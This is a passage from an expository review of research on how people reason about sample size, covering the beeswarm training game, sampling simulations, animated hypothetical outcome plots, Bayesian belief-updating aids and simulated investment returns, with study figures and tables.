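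The pupils' scores improved significantly, especially on questions about drawing conclusions from samples. They also improved in the topics that Dutch ninth-graders normally study, such as averages and graphs, even though the course focused on sampling. Van Dijke-Droogers and colleagues compared the results with those of 217 pupils who had followed the usual curriculum, and the comparison also favored the course.

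The usual curriculum does not cover drawing conclusions from samples before tenth grade, so some advantage on that topic is unsurprising. The researchers also wrote many of the questions on it to match what the course taught. The tests covered statistical literacy in general, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that pupils would do better on the hospital problem. Pupils took one test before the course and one after it, so the trial could not measure how much they retained.

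## A game in which players watch a sample grow

Whereas the German lessons were for children who had only recently learned about the law of large numbers, Bishop and colleagues built an online game, the beeswarm task, for people who might one day run their own studies. Yoon and colleagues' training game taught the general lesson that small samples are risky, but such people also need to know how much data a study takes. In the beeswarm task, two groups of points grow on the screen while the player decides whether the groups really differ. Players improved at the game but afterwards did no better on written questions about sample size.

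The study was a registered report, meaning the journal had accepted its plan in advance. All 100 participants had studied a life or social science at university for at least a term. Most were under 25, and nine had doctorates.

### How a trial works

The player acts as a researcher comparing a treated group with a control group. Each trial begins with 10 pink points for the control group and 10 blue points for the treated group, with a bar at each group's mean. In half the trials, the blue points come from a population whose mean is 0.3 standard deviations higher than the control population's. In the other half, both groups come from the same population.

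The player can answer "Blue > Pink" or "Blue = Pink" at once, or wait. Every two seconds the groups double in size, from 10 points each to 20, 40, 80, 160 and finally 320. Each larger sample includes all the earlier points, and the smaller samples stay on the screen beside it.

A correct answer earns 4 points and a mistake loses 4. A correct answer given just when the evidence first becomes strong enough earns 2 extra points. After every answer, the groups grow to 320 data points each, and the player sees the right answer, the score and the shapes of the full distributions. The game has 80 trials in four blocks of 20, and players receive a fee of £7.50 plus a penny for each point they score.

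Small groups are often misleading. With 10 points in each group, the blue mean is below the pink mean in a quarter of the trials with a real effect, and more than 0.3 above it in a quarter of the trials without one. A player who keeps answering early will therefore keep making mistakes, and Bishop and colleagues hoped players would learn from this.

### The 40-to-1 standard

The player earns the 2-point bonus by answering correctly at the smallest group size at which the data are 40 times more probable under one possibility than under the other. The two possibilities are an effect of 0.3 and no effect.

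Suppose each group has n points, the true effect is d if there is one, and the player sees a difference of D between the two means. Take the standard deviation as known to be 1. The difference between the means then has a standard error of √(2/n), and it follows a normal curve centred on d if there is an effect and on 0 if there is none. Dividing the height of the first curve at D by the height of the second gives the odds in favour of an effect. Their natural logarithm is

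n·d·(D − d/2)/2

The evidence is neutral when D is halfway between 0 and d, a midpoint of 0.15 in this game. A larger difference favours an effect, and a smaller one favours no effect. Because the formula multiplies by n, the same difference counts for more in a larger sample. A difference of 0.5 looks impressive with 10 points per group, but the formula gives 0.525, or odds of 1.7 to 1. A difference of 0.3 with 160 per group gives 3.6, or about 37 to 1. With 320 per group and the same difference, the odds are over 1,300 to 1, since doubling the sample squares the odds.

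The formula also shows what players could expect at each group size:

| Points per group | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for 40 to 1 in favour of an effect | Trials with odds of at least 40 to 1 either way | Correct answers if the player picks the likelier option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 2.61 | almost none | 63% |
| 20 | 0.32 | 1.38 | almost none | 68% |
| 40 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 2% | 75% |
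| 80 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 16% | 83% |
| 160 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 49% | 91% |
| 320 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 82% | 97% |

Players could not calculate these odds from the screen. They could only see the gap between the bars and how much the two swarms of points overlapped.

Players could also earn a good score without judging the evidence at each stage, because only the bonus rewarded them for knowing when they had enough data. Without bonuses, a player who always picked the likelier option would average about 21 points in a block of 20 trials by answering at 10 data points per group, and about 75 by waiting ten seconds per trial for 320.

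### Three pilots

Bishop and colleagues tried three versions of the game before the main study, and players improved in only one of them.

In the first pilot, the screen did not mark the group means, and each set of points faded as the next one appeared. Players got 65% of the answers right, about as many as a good judge could get right with 10 points per group. Only a few learned to wait longer, and some answered earlier as the game went on. The best players had mostly waited from the start.

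For the second pilot, with 30 people, the researchers added the bars, kept the earlier points visible, gave players four practice trials and increased the rewards. These players improved, but their average waiting time did not rise significantly. Most were already unwilling to trust tiny samples when they started. In the first block, players gave roughly 63% of their answers at 160 or 320 points per group, and fewer than 3% at 10 or 20.

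In the third pilot, 20 people chose a sample size from a menu before seeing any data, as a researcher must when planning a study. They lost one point for each step up in size. Players did not improve, and the scoring may explain why. If a correct answer still earned 4 points and a mistake still lost 4, the better accuracy from each step up gained players only about half a point. The smallest sample then scored best, even allowing for the bonus, so players had no reason to learn to choose larger ones.

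### What players learned in the main study

The main study used the second version. Bishop and colleagues left out two people who had already answered at least five of the six sample-size questions correctly, and compared the other 98 players' earnings in the first and last blocks. Earnings rose, and the data were 164 times more probable if players had improved than if they had not (this ratio is the Bayes factor).

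Nearly all of this evidence came from the first 50 participants. A coding error had put their quiz questions in the wrong order, so the researchers recruited 50 more people, who played the same game. The Bayes factor was 181 for the first group but 0.7 for the second, which slightly favours no improvement. The improvement is probably real, but the first group's results alone may exaggerate it.

In the last block, players who waited longer earned more (r = 0.47). The scoring would produce this correlation whether or not they understood why waiting helped, because the likelier option is more often correct in larger samples.

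When asked about their strategy, 37 of the 98 players wrote that waiting or larger samples made their answers more reliable. These players waited longer as the game went on and earned more in the last block than the other 61, who seemed to rely on the gap between the bars. But they had also done better before the game, when they got an average of 2.3 of the six sample-size questions right, compared with 1.5 for the others. The instructions had told everyone that collecting more evidence "can make you more sure of your decision". The game may have led these players to act on something they already knew.

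### The quiz

Players took a quiz before and after the game, with different questions each time. Each quiz had six questions on basic probability and six on sample size. Every question had four possible answers, and players earned 3p for each one they answered correctly.

The 98 players averaged 1.77 correct answers on the six sample-size questions before the game and 1.70 after it. Random guessing would give 1.5. They did better on the probability questions, averaging 3.3 before the game, so carelessness alone does not explain the low sample-size scores.

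Given the reported spread of the scores, the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from roughly −0.4 to +0.3 questions. That rules out an average gain of half a question or more, but the game could still have helped a few players.

Players who improved most at the game did not improve more on the quiz. The Bayes factor for a link was 0.1, so the data were ten times more probable without a link than with one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because players' scores on the sample-size questions before the game hardly predicted their scores afterwards, and a modest link is easy to miss when scores are that noisy. In simulations before the study, Bishop and colleagues had estimated only a 48% chance of detecting the link if a third of the players learned from the game and each of them answered one more question correctly.

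One question resembled the hospital problem but used averages instead of percentages. Before the game, half the participants answered that sample size made no difference. This was still the most common answer after the game, although players had spent 80 trials watching the bars for small groups fluctuate more than those for large ones.

Two other questions differed only in sample size, which was 10 in one and 160 in the other. Each came in two versions, and about 50 people answered each version before the game.

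In one version, participants had to decide whether some animals had been poisoned. With 10 animals the data were inconclusive, and 32 people correctly asked for more. With 160 animals the evidence of poisoning was overwhelming, but 29 people still wanted to test 100 more.

The other version was about archaeology. Participants read about a sample with a mean of 158 and judged whether it came from a population with a mean of 160 or one with a mean of 158, both with a standard deviation of 6. A sample of 10 favours the second population by only 1.7 to 1, while a sample of 160 favours it by more than 7,000 to 1. Thirty-four people who read about a sample of 10 judged the two populations equally likely, as did 29 who read about a sample of 160.

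Most people asked for more data whether each group had 10 points or 160, so they were not responding to the size of the sample, and their requests don't show that they understood the danger of small samples. The game did not change this. Players often saw a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations with 160 points per group, and learned each time whether it was real, but they still did not treat such a difference as strong evidence in the quiz.

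### Why the improvement did not carry over

Players may have learned to wait without learning why waiting helps. Always waiting for the last screen is a simple rule that works well in the game, and players can follow it without understanding how the standard error shrinks. The rule doesn't help in a quiz, where the sample never grows. This explanation fits the players who said they had waited, since they did well at the game but not on the second quiz. It does not explain the requests for 100 more animals, because people made those before they had played.

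The game may also have hidden the sampling distribution, which players most needed to see, because it showed only one pair of growing samples at a time. The pupils who rolled dice could compare their graphs with their classmates', but a player of the game would have had to remember the bars from dozens of trials to picture the distribution. That requires thinking about many means at once, which Brown's student found so difficult.

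The quiz questions also looked very different from the game, with written stories instead of swarms of points, but some were similar in substance. One asked how many people a study needs to be confident of finding an effect of 0.3, and the right answer was 300 per group. Players had just spent most of an hour looking at effects of exactly that size in groups of up to 320. About a third had chosen the right answer before the game, and the pattern of answers was almost the same afterwards. If the main problem were a lack of similarity between the quiz and the game, answers to this question should have improved.

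Bishop and colleagues describe the training as relatively brief, so more practice might have helped. But the 25-minute lesson on extreme cases was shorter and still improved pupils' answers to questions like the hospital problem. Pupils in that lesson practised the same sort of reasoning they were tested on, so the kind of practice may matter more than the amount.

Bishop and colleagues mainly blame the lack of explicit teaching. Nobody told the players how the game related to the quiz or why the bars stabilized. The researchers cite a web tutorial by Aberson and colleagues (2000), which combined repeated sampling with a full discussion of the standard error and improved students' understanding of the central limit theorem. They suggest having people answer a question, simulate data for the same problem and explain their reasoning.

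An experiment published in the same year casts doubt on whether explanation alone would be enough. In *The Counterintuitive Interpretations Learned from Putatively Intuitive Simulations*, Gok and Goldstone (2022) randomly assigned 141 American undergraduates to one of two lessons on sampling distributions. One group read the rules and the reasons for them, illustrated with still pictures. The other predicted what would happen, ran an interactive simulation and filled in the missing words of an explanation. Students in the two groups spent about the same time on their lessons, a little over 20 minutes, and neither lesson worked significantly better on any type of question. These are the results for both groups together:

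| Type of question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs like those in the lesson | 31% | 49% |
| The rules themselves | 48% | 60% |
| New problems, mostly stories without graphs | 52% | 49% |

Students learned to recognise the right graph and state the right rule, but could not apply either to problems like the one about the hospitals. The simulation also seems to have confused some of them. When asked to explain why the sample mean gets closer to the population mean in larger samples, 12% of the simulation group wrote that the standard deviation increases with sample size, while nobody in the other group did. Gok and Goldstone think the graph of a single sample and the graph of many means looked too much alike.

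Explicit teaching has worked better when it included practice on everyday problems, as in Fong and colleagues' lessons, or on the same kind of problem as in the test, as in Sedlmeier's training. A better version of the game might therefore stop after some trials, ask a written question about the samples on the screen and explain the answer. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### The missing comparisons

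The lack of an untrained group matters most for interpreting the improvement in the game. Some of that improvement may have come from getting used to the two-second pace or the scoring, which players could do without learning anything about evidence. A second group playing without feedback would have shown how much of it did.

A training game can include a control group, as *VisQuiz* (2022) did. In that study, 80 people judged sizes in charts over 120 trials. Some got feedback in the middle stage, and the control group did not. With bubble charts, the feedback group still did better than the control group in the last stage, after the feedback had stopped. However, judging sizes is much simpler than judging evidence, and the study did not test retention after a delay, since the last stage came at the end of the same experiment.

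The players in the beeswarm task took their second quiz right after the game, and the researchers did not test them again, so even the improvement in the game may have been short-lived. A delayed test would also have shown whether players later connected the game with other problems, such as planning a study. A later connection seems unlikely, since they did not make one within the hour.

Sedlmeier had already noted that control groups are rare in this field, and *How do students reason about statistical sampling with computer simulations?* found no controlled experiment among 33 studies published between 2002 and 2022. In one of the larger studies, 221 Belgian undergraduates learned what a sampling distribution consists of but had difficulty with the effect of sample size in questions without graphs.

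### Scientists who could look at chance results

People made better use of simulated data in an experiment reported in *Use of significance test logic by scientists in a novel reasoning task* (Morey and Hoekstra, 2019). In it, 506 scientists and trainees ran imaginary experiments to find out which of two teams of Christmas elves, the Jinglies or the Sparklies, made toys faster.

Each experiment appeared as a single point on the screen. The further the point was to the left or right, the stronger the evidence for one team, but the scale had no numbers. Participants could choose larger samples, which took longer to return a result, but they never learned the actual sizes, which ranged from 10 to 200 elves per team. The evidence from each experiment was a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of

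δ√(n/2)

where δ is the true difference in standard deviations and n is the number of elves in each team. For a difference of 0.3, the mean is 0.67 in the smallest experiments and 3 in the largest.

Participants could also request results from experiments in which the computer had assigned elves to the teams at random, so that any difference was due to chance. These results appeared instantly, and participants looked at a median of 152. They could see how far from the centre points fell by chance alone.

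Most players reached sensible conclusions. Of the 370 for whom one team really was faster, only two chose the wrong team, although many failed to detect small differences. Of the 136 for whom the teams were equal, 20 (15%) wrongly reported a difference. That is three times the usual 5% error rate, but the players had no numbers or statistical software.

Morey and Hoekstra also checked whether participants were comparing their results with chance. They randomly gave each participant one of two horizontal scales. A result at the usual 5% threshold appeared about twice as far from the centre on the wide scale as on the other. Participants reported a difference about 22% of the time at that threshold on either scale, whereas they would have reported one more readily on the wide scale if they had judged by distance alone. When asked how they had decided, 72% described comparing their experiments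 with the chance results or using the chance results to judge random variation. The instructions had mentioned that use but had not explained how to do it.

In the elf task, Morey and Hoekstra's participants could look at a sampling distribution whenever they liked, and only had to judge whether their own results stood out from it. In the beeswarm task, Bishop and colleagues' players knew the sample size and had to work out for themselves how much chance could affect results at that size. Someone could therefore do well at the elf task without knowing that means vary less in larger samples.

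The participants also differed. Morey and Hoekstra recruited working scientists and trainees through social media, and people who dislike statistics may have been less likely to take part. The experiment did not try to teach anything or test participants on other problems, so it is not evidence of transfer. It does suggest that scientists can reason well about chance when they can see results produced by chance next to their own.

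Researchers can create the same conditions by simulating a study many times before they run it. *How big a sample do I need?*, a textbook chapter on power, takes this approach with a chart based on one in Bishop and colleagues' paper. Each dot is the mean of a whole simulated sample, and the chart shows many of these means side by side at every sample size from 10 to 320. The chapter explains what the dots represent and points out how much the means vary. Players of the game never saw the means laid out this way.

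## Animated charts that show one possible sample after another

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animated chart in which each frame shows one random draw from a distribution, unlike the textbook's power chart, which shows many simulated means side by side. People who watch these animations answer some questions about uncertainty far more accurately than people who look at error bars. But the animations help readers much less to respond correctly to sample size, and researchers have hardly tested whether readers' judgment is any better once the chart is gone.

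### What a frame shows

Suppose the office that measures 25 men a day wants to show how uncertain one day's mean height is. To make the chart, a designer would:

1. take the estimated sampling distribution, a normal curve centred on 178 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm
2. draw one value from it at random, say 179.3 cm, and plot it as a horizontal line in the first frame
3. replace that line with a new draw a fraction of a second later, keeping the axis fixed, and repeat.

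The reader sees a line that jumps about, mostly between 174 and 182 cm. She can judge how often the mean would exceed 180 cm by counting the frames in which the line is above that mark.

An error bar is harder to read because it has no fixed meaning. For these 25 men, it could run from 174 to 182 cm (a 95% confidence interval), from 176 to 180 cm (one standard error either way), from 168 to 188 cm (one standard deviation) or from 158 to 198 cm (95% of individual men). The reader has to know which of these the bar shows and what can be concluded from it.

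Animation does not fully remove this problem, because the designer still chooses what a frame shows. If each frame showed one man's height, a larger sample would not make the line steadier. Each frame has to show a statistic calculated from a whole sample, as in the "dance of the means", a teaching animation by the psychologist Geoff Cumming.

### Counting frames instead of reading bars

The first experiment on these charts appeared in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015). The researchers told 288 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk that scientists had measured chemicals in many vials of seawater. A third saw animated charts in which each frame showed the measurements from one vial for 0.4 seconds. Another third saw error bars covering 95% of the vials, and the rest saw violin plots, which are widest where measurements are most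 common.

Some questions asked how often a vial contained more chemical B than chemical A. In one case, A had a mean of 50 and B a mean of 60, both with a standard deviation of 10. To work out the answer from error bars, a reader has to know that B minus A has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1. The mean difference of 10 is therefore 0.71 standard deviations above zero, and B is larger in 76% of vials. A reader of the animated chart only has to notice how often B's line is higher.

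The table gives the average distance from the correct answer in percentage points. For comparison, the last column shows the error of someone who ignored the chart and always answered 50%.

| Correct answer | Animated chart | Violin plot | Error bars | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 | 9 |
| 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 | 26 |
| 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 | 46 |
| 85% (A and B rise and fall together) | 10 | 63 | 60 | 35 |
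| 66% (B larger than both A and C) | 14 | 37 | 36 | 16 |

People who saw the animated charts answered every question far more accurately than people who saw the static ones. However, the static charts were a weak comparison, because in all but one case their readers did worse than someone who always answered 50%. On the question whose correct answer was 76%, more than half the people who saw error bars were about 50 points too low, although B's mean was plainly higher. Hullman and colleagues suspected a fault in their instructions, found none, and concluded that many people had no idea how to make a good guess.

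The fourth question was also an unfair test of the static charts, which cannot show that two quantities rise and fall together. Someone who read the error bars perfectly and assumed that A and B were independent would have answered 59%, which is 26 points too low.

Animation helped little or not at all with questions about a single chemical, and sometimes led to worse answers. When measurements varied widely, viewers of the animation misjudged the mean by 9.6 parts per million on average, compared with 4.2 for violin plots and 2.1 for error bars, which mark the mean with a line. Viewers of the animation were also slightly worse at judging how often a widely varying measurement fell between two limits.

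Viewers of an animation see only a limited number of frames, so their estimates have a standard error too. This explains little of their error in judging the mean, though. Viewers saw a median of 89 frames, and the standard deviation of the values shown was 17 parts per million. Someone who averaged 89 frames perfectly would typically be off by about 1.4 parts per million. Most of the error must have come from the difficulty of averaging a line that keeps moving.

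Hullman and colleagues avoided sampling distributions because people often misunderstand them. Their experiment therefore shows that people can read probabilities from an animation, but not that they learn anything about sample size.

### Judging a trend

Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, gave people a task closer to drawing conclusions from a sample. Participants played a newspaper editor who sees how many jobs an economy added in each month of one year and chooses a headline. The true figure either stayed at 150,000 a month or rose from 150,000 in January to 350,000 in December. Random variation with a standard deviation of 95,000 a month often hid the difference. Two reference charts next to the year's figures showed what each trend could produce. The design came from a 2014 article in the New York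 Times.

In the first experiment, 50 people judged 60 years using reference charts with error bars and 60 using animated ones. Kale and colleagues measured the evidence in each year's figures as the ratio of their probability under one trend to their probability under the other, and estimated the ratio each person needed to be right about 75% of the time. On average, that ratio was about a fifth as large with the animated charts as with error bars, although the confidence interval ran from almost no advantage to a much greater one.

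Error bars are a weak baseline, so the second experiment compared animation with a static chart that drew 50 possible years as lines in one picture. Animation at 0.4 seconds a frame again did better. The average difference came largely from a minority, mostly users of the static chart, who found the task very hard. Animation at 0.1 seconds a frame had a smaller advantage, perhaps because viewers could no longer take in the separate frames, and that advantage could easily have been due to chance.

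These viewers had to judge which of two explanations better fit a noisy sample, much like the players of the beeswarm task. But every sample covered 12 months, so the experiments could not show whether animation makes people respond to sample size.

Marking the mean on a chart can also lead readers to overlook uncertainty. Many players of the beeswarm task relied on the gap between the bars that marked the two means. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested animated plots and three kinds of static chart, each with and without a mark for the mean. Adding the mark slightly biased people's judgements.

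*Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020) reports that people who saw 95% confidence intervals overestimated how much a treatment helped and were willing to pay more for it than people who saw intervals covering individual outcomes. They also underestimated how much individual outcomes vary. Like the people who drew soldiers' heights for Sedlmeier, they seem to have mistaken a sampling distribution, which narrows as samples grow, for a frequency distribution. Animated outcomes reduced the error more than changing the axis scale did.

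### The sample size that readers act on

In *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019) found a way to use people's beliefs before and after they see a chart to calculate how much weight they give a sample. Asking people whether the sample is large does not reveal this weight.

The method treats a belief about a percentage as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0% to 100% with two parameters, α and β. The parameters work like counts. Someone whose belief is Beta(4, 6) is about as sure as if she had started with no opinion worth mentioning and seen 4 people who fit a description and 6 who don't. If a belief has mean m and standard deviation s, the total count is

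α + β = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

so a narrower belief implies a larger count. When new data arrive, Bayes' rule says simply to add their counts to the old ones. The researchers can therefore subtract the counts before the chart from the counts afterwards to find how much data would justify the change.

Suppose a woman is asked what share of women in the technology industry feel that their mental health often affects their work. Her beliefs, with counts rounded, are:

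| | Mean | Standard deviation | Fit the description | Don't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chart | 40% | 15 points | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| After the chart | 24% | 6 points | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Difference | | | 8 | 32 | 40 |

She has changed her mind as if the chart described 40 women. If it described 158, of whom 27 fit the description, she should have ended with counts of 31 and 137, which give a mean of about 18% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

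Kim and colleagues asked 800 people for their beliefs in one of four ways, such as giving five guesses with a confidence rating for each, or distributing 100 balls among ranges of values. Half saw the survey of 158 women, and the other half saw data on dementia among 750,000 residents of assisted living centres. The median perceived sample size was 41 for the survey and 52 for the dementia data, although the second dataset was more than 4,700 times as large. The means were 212 and 360.

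For a percentage near 40%, the standard error is about 7 points with a sample of 52 and 0.06 points with a sample of 750,000. The typical reader of the larger dataset was therefore more than a hundred times as uncertain as the data justified. This fits non-belief in the law of large numbers. The same pattern appeared when the researchers swapped the sample sizes, giving the survey the huge one and the dementia data the small one, so the topic did not cause it.

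The chart may have been part of the cause, as Kim and colleagues accept. It showed people as small icons, each standing for 600 residents in the larger dataset, so readers saw about 1,250 icons instead of 750,000. The model also assumes that the data are a fair sample and that readers trust them. Someone who suspects that the centres kept poor records has good reason to remain unsure, however many residents the records cover. People may also be unable to express a belief as narrow as a tenth of a percentage point, particularly when they can only put balls into ranges 5 points wide.

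A later experiment makes the icons a less likely explanation. In *Causal Support*, Kale, Wu and Hullman (2021) showed 408 people data on whether a treatment prevented a disease, with samples of 100 to 1,500. One kind of chart had a separate circle for each person in the sample. People who used these charts or bar charts still responded less to the evidence in larger samples than they should have, and less than they did in smaller ones. No chart was reliably better than a table of numbers.

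### What animation adds

In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues animated the same icon charts. Each frame showed a percentage that a new sample of the same size might give, so the animation did show a sampling distribution. With 158 women, the standard error is 3 points, and the percentage visibly moves from frame to frame. With 750,000 residents it hardly moves at all. These were the perceived sample sizes:

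| Actual sample size | Static chart, median | Animated chart, median | Static chart, mean | Animated chart, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 97 | 166 | 326 | 327 |
| 750,000 | 216 | 734 | 810 | 60,269 |

Animation brought the median estimate close to the true figure for the small sample. For the large sample, it more than tripled the median estimate, but that was still only about a thousandth of the true figure. The mean was much higher than the median because a few people came to treat the dataset as enormous.

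The researchers also measured how far people's final beliefs were from what Bayes' rule prescribed. On their logarithmic scale, animation reduced the gap by 0.15, only about a tenth of the 1.54 that having the large dataset added. These estimates are rougher than those in the earlier experiment because half the participants never gave their initial beliefs, so the researchers substituted an average from other people.

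Viewers cannot tell very large samples apart by watching an animation. With 750,000 residents, the standard error is less than one icon out of 1,250, so successive frames look almost identical. They would look nearly as still with several hundred thousand fewer residents. This matters little in practice, since both samples are very accurate, but viewers also have to infer from the stillness that the figure is reliable, and many apparently did not.

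Piccolotto, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty Visualization With jk-Plots*, address sample size more directly. Their charts show how the number of observations affects the precision of an estimate, such as a mean, by combining the observations with several models that could plausibly have produced them. They demonstrated the charts on artificial datasets of different sizes and interviewed specialists about possible uses. Such interviews can suggest where a chart would be useful, but they can't establish whether it makes readers' judgements more accurate.

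### Comparing the data with the reader's own beliefs

A chart could show readers how much a sample should change their minds. In *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data*, Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020) tested two ways of doing this with 4,800 people. Participants first gave their best estimate of a percentage and dragged the ends of a bar to show how sure they were. They then saw data from a sample of 158 or 5,208.

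One aid was a sentence comparing the amount of information in the data with the amount in the reader's initial belief. The woman in the example, whose belief held as much information as a survey of 10 people, would read that a survey of 158 holds about 16 times as much. The other aid was a drawing of the belief she should now hold, according to Bayes' rule. The researchers compared both aids with a static chart that showed the uncertainty in the data as a shaded interval.

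In a sample of 158 people, both aids brought beliefs closer to Bayes' rule. The effects were small to moderate. If we picked at random one person who had an aid and one who had only the shaded interval, the person with the aid would be closer to the rule 57% to 59% of the time.

When the sample had 5,208 people, the results depended on the topic. The drawing helped a little for data on dementia, but the sentence did not. Neither helped for data on opinions about abortion. Participants were more likely to suspect that somebody had manipulated the abortion data, which may explain why they resisted it. The sentence may also have failed because large multiples are hard to use. If a reader's prior belief carries as much information as a sample of 10 people, a sample of 5,208 carries 521 times as much, and few readers can picture how that should change their uncertainty.

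Even the drawing mainly helped people correct their estimates. It did little to make them as certain as the data justified, although it showed the correct answer. About 30% of people who saw a small sample ended up too certain, compared with fewer than 17% of those who saw a large one.

Stating a belief before seeing the data may help by itself. Kim and colleagues found signs of this when they compared whole groups, and Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues tested it directly in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023). They asked 80 people about 16 relationships, such as whether programmers with higher incomes have more free time. Half the participants first set the slope of a line to show what they expected. An animated scatterplot, refreshed five times a second, then showed them data their belief implied. Everyone then saw a sample of 9 or 40 points and described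 what they thought the true relationship was.

People who had stated their expectations were right 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the others. Of the relationships they reported, 47% did not exist, compared with 53.5% for the others. The animation may not explain the difference, since the others used the same tool after seeing the sample.

The improvement could also have arisen without any better judgment of samples. The researchers had set the true relationships to match what 40 other people believed on average, so anyone reminded of a common belief would score higher by sticking to it, whatever the data showed. Consistent with this, the advantage was about as large for reliable samples as for misleading ones. If common beliefs had been wrong, stating them first might have made people less accurate.

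Even people who had stated their expectations drew correct conclusions from large samples only 66% of the time. In the researchers' simulations, about 94% of samples of 40 points had a slope close to the true one, and participants saw only large samples that did. Some people rejected these samples for conflicting with their expectations, and one wrote that "the sample is wrong in some sense". In a second experiment, with 120 people, Koonchanok and colleagues added a shaded band showing where further data would probably fall, or highlighted the points that contradicted the person's belief. Neither addition reliably improved the answers.

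### When the chart is no longer there

An animated chart can help readers without teaching them anything. Someone who counts animation frames to compare two chemicals may understand error bars no better the next time she sees them. This hardly matters for a news site, because the chart is there whenever readers need it. But a sampling aid meant to correct the law of small numbers has to change how people judge samples that come without an animation.

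The main experiments on animated charts did not give people a new dataset without the aid or test them again after a delay. Participants in the seawater experiment answered with the chart in front of them. In the 2020 study of Bayesian assistance, people gave their final beliefs on the next screen, but those beliefs concerned the same percentage they had just seen.

The first jobs experiment incidentally provided a partial test of whether animated charts teach people about random variation. Half its participants used the animated charts for 60 trials and then switched to error bars, with new data each time. Those who started with animation responded to the evidence more consistently, possibly because they had learned something about random variation. But participants became more consistent in the second half whichever chart came first, so Kale and colleagues could not separate such learning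 from ordinary practice. They describe lasting improvement in statistical literacy as an open question and recommend following people over time.

In *Imagining Replications*, Hullman, Kay and colleagues (2017) tested people's memory in a controlled study where people predicted graphically how uncertain an experiment's results were. Making such predictions and seeing the uncertainty as separate outcomes improved people's recall and estimates of how much an effect could vary. Unlike reading a probability off the screen, recalling an effect's uncertainty requires people to remember information after the chart is gone.

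Some more recent work is about something other than sample size. *Evaluating judgment of spatial correlation in visual displays of scalar field distributions* (2025), which cites both the seawater and the jobs experiments, is about judging whether values at different places on a map, such as temperatures, tend to vary together.

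## Simulated outcomes as an aid to investment and risk decisions

Some programs let people randomly sample possible outcomes of a decision, such as next year's return on an investment, instead of relying on a written description. People often estimate probabilities better this way. But a sample that is too small can leave out rare dangers, and in investment experiments the benefits were uneven, brief or hard to repeat.

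### Counting outcomes instead of calculating

Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, asked whether experience could help people where they do not understand a description. They used seven well-known probability problems, including the hospital problem and the Monty Hall problem. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, only one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the contestant switch to the last one. Switching wins two times in three, because it wins whenever the first choice was wrong, but most people think it makes no difference. If a program plays the game 100 times and always switches, it will win about 67 games, give or take 5, so anyone watching can see that switching wins more often without knowing why.

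Participants with different amounts of statistical training answered with and without simulated outcomes. An earlier version of the paper, *Experiencing simulated outcomes* (2010), reports that even those without training made accurate judgements after watching the outcomes, and that many preferred this format. The results were the same in a second experiment, in which people used a regression analysis (an estimate of how one quantity changes with another) to judge investments.

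This result is striking for problems that most people get wrong. But a simulation of the hospital problem counts the days with more than 60% boys at each hospital, so the user only has to compare the two totals. Someone can do that and still not expect small samples to vary more than large ones in the next problem.

Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, argue that babies can seem better at statistics than adults because babies are tested through experience and adults through description. In one kind of experiment, eight-month-old babies watch someone draw five balls from a box without looking. When the babies are then shown the contents of the box, they look longer if the sample was an unlikely one. Adults make many errors in probability, but they usually get their problems in writing. In *Experiencing statistical information improves children's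 and adults' inferences*, children who experienced the information piece by piece did better than adults who read about it. Experience is not always enough, though, since Camerer's traders still overreacted to samples after 50 rounds.

Simple counts may also help as much as drawing samples. Nellen and Lovett (2005), in *Smart Sampling without Reinforcement*, asked 100 students to estimate what share of a stack of animal photos showed fish. Half looked through the photos one at a time for as long as they liked. The others read how many fish and other animals had turned up so far. Both groups picked the right range about 70% of the time, but the ranges were 20 percentage points wide, which would hide small differences. This fits Sedlmeier's finding that people reason better with counts than with probabilities. A sampling program therefore needs to do better than a clear table of counts, not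 just better than a description that few people understand.

### Sampling returns before investing

Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) applied simulated experience to investing with a "risk tool" that let people draw possible returns for as long as they wanted and then built up a graph of the whole distribution. People who used it put more money into a risky fund, felt better informed and were more confident than people who got the information in other ways.

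In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015) tested whether the same people would change their minds. They offered 105 students in Zurich five products, ranging from a guaranteed return of 3.6% to a stock index with no protection. The students read that the index returned 8.2% a year on average with a standard deviation of 18%, and saw the ranges that contained 50, 90 and 95 of every 100 yearly returns. They then chose a product, with about 20 Swiss francs at stake.

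Next, they drew 30 yearly returns of the index by hand, followed by 20 for each product, and chose again. Just over half changed their choice, with 35% taking more risk and 16% taking less. They also estimated several probabilities before the simulation and again after the first 30 draws. These are the median estimates:

| Yearly return of the index | True probability | Before drawing | After 30 draws |
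|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 23.3% | 35% | 25% |
| Loss of more than 10% | 16.7% | 20% | 15% |
| Loss of more than 20% | 9.4% | 10% | 5% |
| Gain of more than 10% | 50.2% | 23% | 30% |
| Gain of more than 20% | 25.6% | 10% | 15% |

The estimate of the chance of any loss improved most, but the description had partly caused the original error. Someone who used the average and standard deviation and assumed a normal curve would have put the chance of a loss at 32%. The true figure was lower because the returns did not follow that curve. Bradbury and colleagues therefore showed another 80 students a detailed bar chart of the returns before their first choice. Drawing returns still improved all five estimates on average and led to riskier choices, though these students, unlike the earlier ones, did not feel better informed afterwards.

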